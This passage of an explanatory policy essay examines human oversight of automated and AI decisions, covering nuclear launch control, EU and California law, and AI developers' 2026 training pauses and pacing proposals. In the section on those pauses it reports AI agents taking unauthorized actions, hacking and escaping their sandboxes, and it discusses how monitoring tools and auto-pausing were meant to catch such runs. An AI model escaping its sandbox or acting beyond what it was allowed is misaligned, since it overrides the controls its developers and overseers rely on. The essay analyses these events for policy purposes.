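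Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, for example through the General Assembly, without the countries that object. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines negotiated a treaty without objecting countries in 1997, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. The treaty helped make mines much less acceptable. But in 2025, after years of following the ban, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided to leave because they feared a Russian invasion and thought mines would give them a large advantage in stopping one.

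### Why nuclear weapons look different

Several governments have promised that people will control the use of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States pledged to keep a person in the loop for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use them, and Britain and France made similar commitments. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

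The Soviet Union came closest to giving up human control over nuclear launches. Its Perimeter system, in service from 1985, could pass on an order to retaliate if leaders had switched it on during a crisis, sensors detected nuclear explosions, and contact with the high command failed. According to David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic version but chose one that required a small crew in a bunker to launch the missiles.

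A country gives up less by keeping humans in control of nuclear launches than a drone unit does by keeping human pilots. A drone that loses its pilot for five seconds may miss, whereas a country with missile submarines at sea can still retaliate the next day. Its leaders would also make the launch decision at most once or twice, so they don't face the workload that leaves an analyst 20 seconds per name. A mistaken launch would probably destroy the country responsible, which therefore bears far more of the loss than a company does in the two-firm game. That isn't sufficient by itself, since the teams in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues cut precautions even though a disaster would leave them with nothing. Leaders also have a selfish reason to keep control, because letting a machine launch missiles would mean giving up their most important power.

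These reasons made the promises easy to make, so the promises are weak evidence that states would keep one that put them at a disadvantage. Nobody can inspect another country's launch software. The advantage of speed could also grow if new sensors made submarines easy to find, because a country that expected to lose its missiles in a first strike would want to launch them quickly.

Human control of the launch also doesn't ensure that the person knows enough to decide well. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. He was right, and he could reach that judgment because he had a reason for doubt that didn't come from the computer.

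His doubt was also statistically sound. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, and that a warning system always detects one but also gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. The chance that an alarm is real is then

(1 in 1,000,000) / (1 in 1,000,000 + 1 in 10,000) ≈ 1%

If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, the chance that an alarm was real would rise only to about 9%, but the people reading the alarms might come to trust them much more. An independent second system helps more. If radar gave false alarms as often as the satellites but for unrelated reasons, an alarm from both on the same day would be about 99% likely to be real. An AI that merged satellite and radar data into a single recommendation could leave a president unable to tell whether the two had agreed.

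## Laws and company commitments that keep decisions with people

Civilian rules have a better chance of working than promises about nuclear weapons, because a court can order a bank to explain how it decided to refuse a loan. But the rules still have to bind the right people, someone has to check compliance, and the penalty for a breach has to exceed what the breach saves. AI companies have also made promises, mostly about how fast they will build new models, and those promises came under pressure in 2026.

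### When advice counts as a decision

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, such as the refusal of an online loan application, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract makes that necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly agrees. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person reach a human, give their view and contest the decision. National data protection authorities can fine a company that breaks these rules up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

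The word "solely" seems to let a lender avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The case that tested this concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how scoring works, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

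In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The judges wanted to close a gap that could have left applicants without an explanation, because the lender makes the formal decision but can't explain the score, and the agency that can explain the score says it doesn't make the decision.

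Whether the ruling applies depends on how much the lender relies on the score. A loan officer who spends ten minutes on each file still draws strongly on the score if the file contains little else. So the ruling covers advice that people follow because they have no other information, as well as advice they approve without reading. It gives no figure for "strongly", and a lender that refuses 60% of low scorers would have a better argument that the ruling doesn't apply to it than one that refuses 98%.

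Courts can also examine whether human review of a decision was real. Uber said that staff in Kraków had reviewed its decisions to dismiss several drivers for suspected fraud, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that this review was little more than symbolic and treated the dismissals as automated. The drivers had to sue to get that ruling, and a company that approves dismissals as a formality can expect that most of the people it dismisses won't sue.

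In 2026, California banned dismissals decided by AI alone. The word "alone" raises the same problem as "solely". A manager who approves forty dismissals from a ranked list in an afternoon has in some sense decided each one, and a worker who thinks otherwise needs records that only the employer has. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in October 2025, would have required an employer who relied primarily on software to have a person gather other evidence. That requirement would address the weakness in the SCHUFA situation more directly than a signature does.

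None of these rules would require the payments company to keep its clerk. Article 22 protects individuals, and most of the company's suppliers are other companies. If the company used AI to choose which clerks to dismiss, the California ban might protect her from being dismissed by software, but the company could still eliminate her job of checking the software.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further by regulating how companies build AI systems. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act's high-risk category includes systems for hiring, credit scoring, policing and running critical infrastructure. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias. A separate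 article requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with enough training and authority.

This doesn't require a person to approve each action. A trained supervisor with a stop button could satisfy Article 14, depending on the risk. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But the Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. In most high-risk areas the developer assesses its own compliance, although national authorities can investigate and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

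The AI Act also gives developers a reason to present their systems as advisory. A system in a listed area is not classed as high-risk if it only performs a preparatory task or doesn't materially influence the decision, unless it profiles individuals. A developer that can show its system only does preparatory work therefore avoids Article 14 altogether, whereas after SCHUFA, a credit agency gains little by calling a score advice if lenders follow it.

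Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law took effect that moved the date to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit. For AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The technical standards that developers were supposed to follow weren't ready, which is a fair reason for waiting. But the delay means the EU relaxed Article 14, its main rule on human oversight, before any company had to obey it, so nobody yet knows how it works in practice.

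### Can a human oversight rule make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such rules can do harm even when everybody obeys them. He examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people can't do. The requirement then legitimises the algorithm, because an agency can answer critics of a faulty system by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. That official also gets the blame when the system goes wrong.

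In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to offend again, although its developer kept the method secret. The court required written warnings about the program's limits and said that the score must not determine the sentence. It accepted a secret formula partly because judges kept their discretion, but nobody had to show that judges could tell a good score from a bad one.

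Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public and its representatives approve it. In the approval experiment, paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, which suggests that many agencies would find their oversight inadequate if they tested it.

Supporters of oversight can reply that a right to human review gives people somebody to argue with, as well as a way to catch errors. Reviewing a decision after a complaint is also easier to do well than checking every case. Suppose a lender decides 10,000 applications and has enough staff to spend two minutes on each. If it automates the decisions and 300 applicants complain, the same staff can spend over an hour on each complaint, and applicants can bring evidence the system never had, such as proof that a debt belonged to somebody else. But people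 who don't know about an error won't complain about it.

Johann Laux, a legal scholar, replies differently in a paper on human oversight under the AI Act. He accepts that overseers may be incompetent or biased, and concludes that institutions should be designed to distrust them, with a second layer of people checking their work. That is close to Green's own remedy, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about what to do until such a system is in place. Repealing a weak oversight rule before anything replaces it would leave people with less protection, but keeping it could let an agency put off the replacement indefinitely.

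### A promise to pause, with a condition attached

AI developers' own promises mostly concern building new models, where no law yet requires a person to lead the work. The best known is Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause over inadequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

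The change fits the two-firm game, in which a company that holds back alone loses business to its rival. But if every developer adopted the same condition, at most one could have to pause, because only one can be significantly ahead, and in a close race none would. Anthropic later described the race as close, with American developers rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic and OpenAI then both stopped parts of their work within months, although no law or rival's promise required them to.

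| When | What the company stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| July and August 2026 | Anthropic: outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and training in higher-risk environments | Several weeks, with some environments still closed at the end of August |
| August 2026 | OpenAI: some reinforcement learning | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | No end date announced in its November essay |
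| November 2026 | Anthropic: the start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks |

The summer pauses followed the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's own incidents. Anthropic told Axios that it needed time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before going back. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both the breach and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the company's highest level of hacking ability.

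OpenAI also announced a tool that would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour and pause the run automatically if they couldn't resolve the alert in that time (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In September another OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox. If, as California alleges, the run continued for two hours after detection, then the tool didn't cover that run, somebody wrongly cleared the alert, or the automatic pause failed, but outsiders can't tell which. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now works on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs pacing others can predict and verify.

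OpenAI's pause in September was the broadest of the four, but it is hard to establish whether it has ended. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman refer to the pause in the past tense and say that it came "at a real competitive cost". They don't say when training resumed, under what safeguards, or how large the cost was. The past tense suggests that the pause is over, but they could have written the same sentence if OpenAI had restarted only part of the work.

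### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to deal with the risks. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding.

The accord brought in companies that had made weaker promises or none, and it partly addresses who should check. It doesn't limit what AI may do without a person or how fast anyone may develop it. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump had already rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". A company could leave the accord at any time, and one that broke it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the government's goodwill.

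Outside evaluation can be a more thorough check than a signature. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. But Zvi Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the developers haven't granted such full access, partly to protect trade secrets. The redactions in METR's October assessment of Anthropic support his account.

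### A six-week delay and a 14-day wait

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a further delay. The company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January so that it could protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if the work wasn't finished by January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers should slow down, but rejects a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first.

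A six-week delay is short, but it is nearly half of a three-month lead. The delay was only partial because smaller research projects continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, though it had released two on 9 November.

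The other measure limits the use of AI to build AI. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and compares the wait to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away.

A simple model shows how much such a wait slows things down. During the wait, researchers carry on with the previous model. If the new one would have made them r times as fast, then work that takes w days during the wait would otherwise have taken w/r days. So

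delay to the next model = w × (1 − 1/r)

If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait delays its successor by 7 days and a 90-day wait by 45. The delay can't exceed the wait, however much the model speeds up research.

The length of the wait matters more if AI becomes able to build its successor quickly. If every generation needs the one before it, a 14-day wait allows 26 generations a year, while the proposed law's wait of 60 to 90 days allows four to six. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations would take AI to the level he fears. That could happen in 84 days with 14-day waits, but would take 12 to 18 months under the proposed law. Häggström, who thinks developers should stop, calls the 14-day offer inadequate. It is inadequate as protection against runaway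 self-improvement, though Amodei describes it as a small first step.

A longer wait would still restrain only the newest model, and an older one that is good enough could build a successor in the meantime. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. An experiment that makes a model easier to control may well make it more useful too.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can see when pretraining begins. However, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in the document it filed on 26 October for its stock market listing. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real, but the filing doesn't show that the extra weeks made the model safer.

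The cost of the delay is also hard to see. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy shares, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, though it gives no support to the idea that they punished it.

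### What OpenAI proposes to measure

Altman and Brockman want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. They say the first test should be whether people can still monitor what the models do. The difficulty is finding a measure that works for every company. They suggest *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text:

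perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Better prediction means a lower number.

Developers can calculate perplexity before a model has learned to do anything useful, so it could give early warning. But it measures only pretraining. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve in reply, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and pointed out that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although almost three years of progress separate them. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress.

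The omission is especially serious for autonomy. Both companies traced the summer's incidents partly to reinforcement learning, but the proposed measure, perplexity, applies to a different stage of training. OpenAI does say that perplexity should be used with other tests, and those tests would have to cover much of what perplexity misses.

The two companies differ most over enforcement. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and to let regulators block the training or use of a dangerous model. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's proposal names no one to verify the limits and sets no penalty for breaking them. The proposal would bind only the companies that agreed to it, and they could later withdraw.

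### Why the companies ask for a law

The pauses show that developers will sometimes hold back without a law, which is more restraint than the two-firm game predicts if the competitive gain is large. The summer pauses are weaker evidence of this because they came just after public incidents. A company facing lawsuits and investigations would bear more of the losses from another accident, which makes restraint the better choice in the game. Anthropic says the November delay followed no incident, so it is better evidence. But every pause was short or partial, and each company decided when to end its own.

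Meanwhile, rivals carried on, with Google releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Altman and Brockman complain of making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Amodei argues that self-regulation isn't enough because one careless company could endanger everybody, and he wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). The companies also can't simply agree among themselves to slow down, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit output. Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination would need the government's support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

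The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to take steps such as publishing safety frameworks or reporting serious incidents. Business Standard notes that none of these laws limits how fast a model may improve its successors.

### Would a law protect the leaders?

Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that smaller competitors can't afford. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, says Anthropic's lobbyists are pushing for a law that covers any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Training the leading models takes about 100 times as many. Sacks argues that a start-up adapting a free model above that threshold would presumably have to comply with the rules in full, according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*.

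The framework Anthropic published in June had a second condition, that a developer have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. That version would exempt Sacks's start-up, so the charge depends on whether the condition stays in the bill itself. A leaked draft has already led one of Anthropic's lobbyists to promise changes on another point, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge for a different reason. He says companies usually capture their regulators slowly and out of sight, whereas this argument is taking place in public.

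Different parts of the proposal would also affect competition differently. Audits and reports would favour the leading companies because they cost roughly the same whatever a company's size. If they came to $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion but over 3% for one earning $600 million. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before companies could use new models to help build their successors would most slow the companies that rely most on AI for their research, probably including Anthropic. A rival a few months behind could use that time to catch up.

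Other critics think the proposal is far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban would remove the question of which company benefits from a delay, but regulators would need a definition of superintelligence they could apply before anyone had built it. The companies are far from agreeing on one, as their exchange over perplexity shows.
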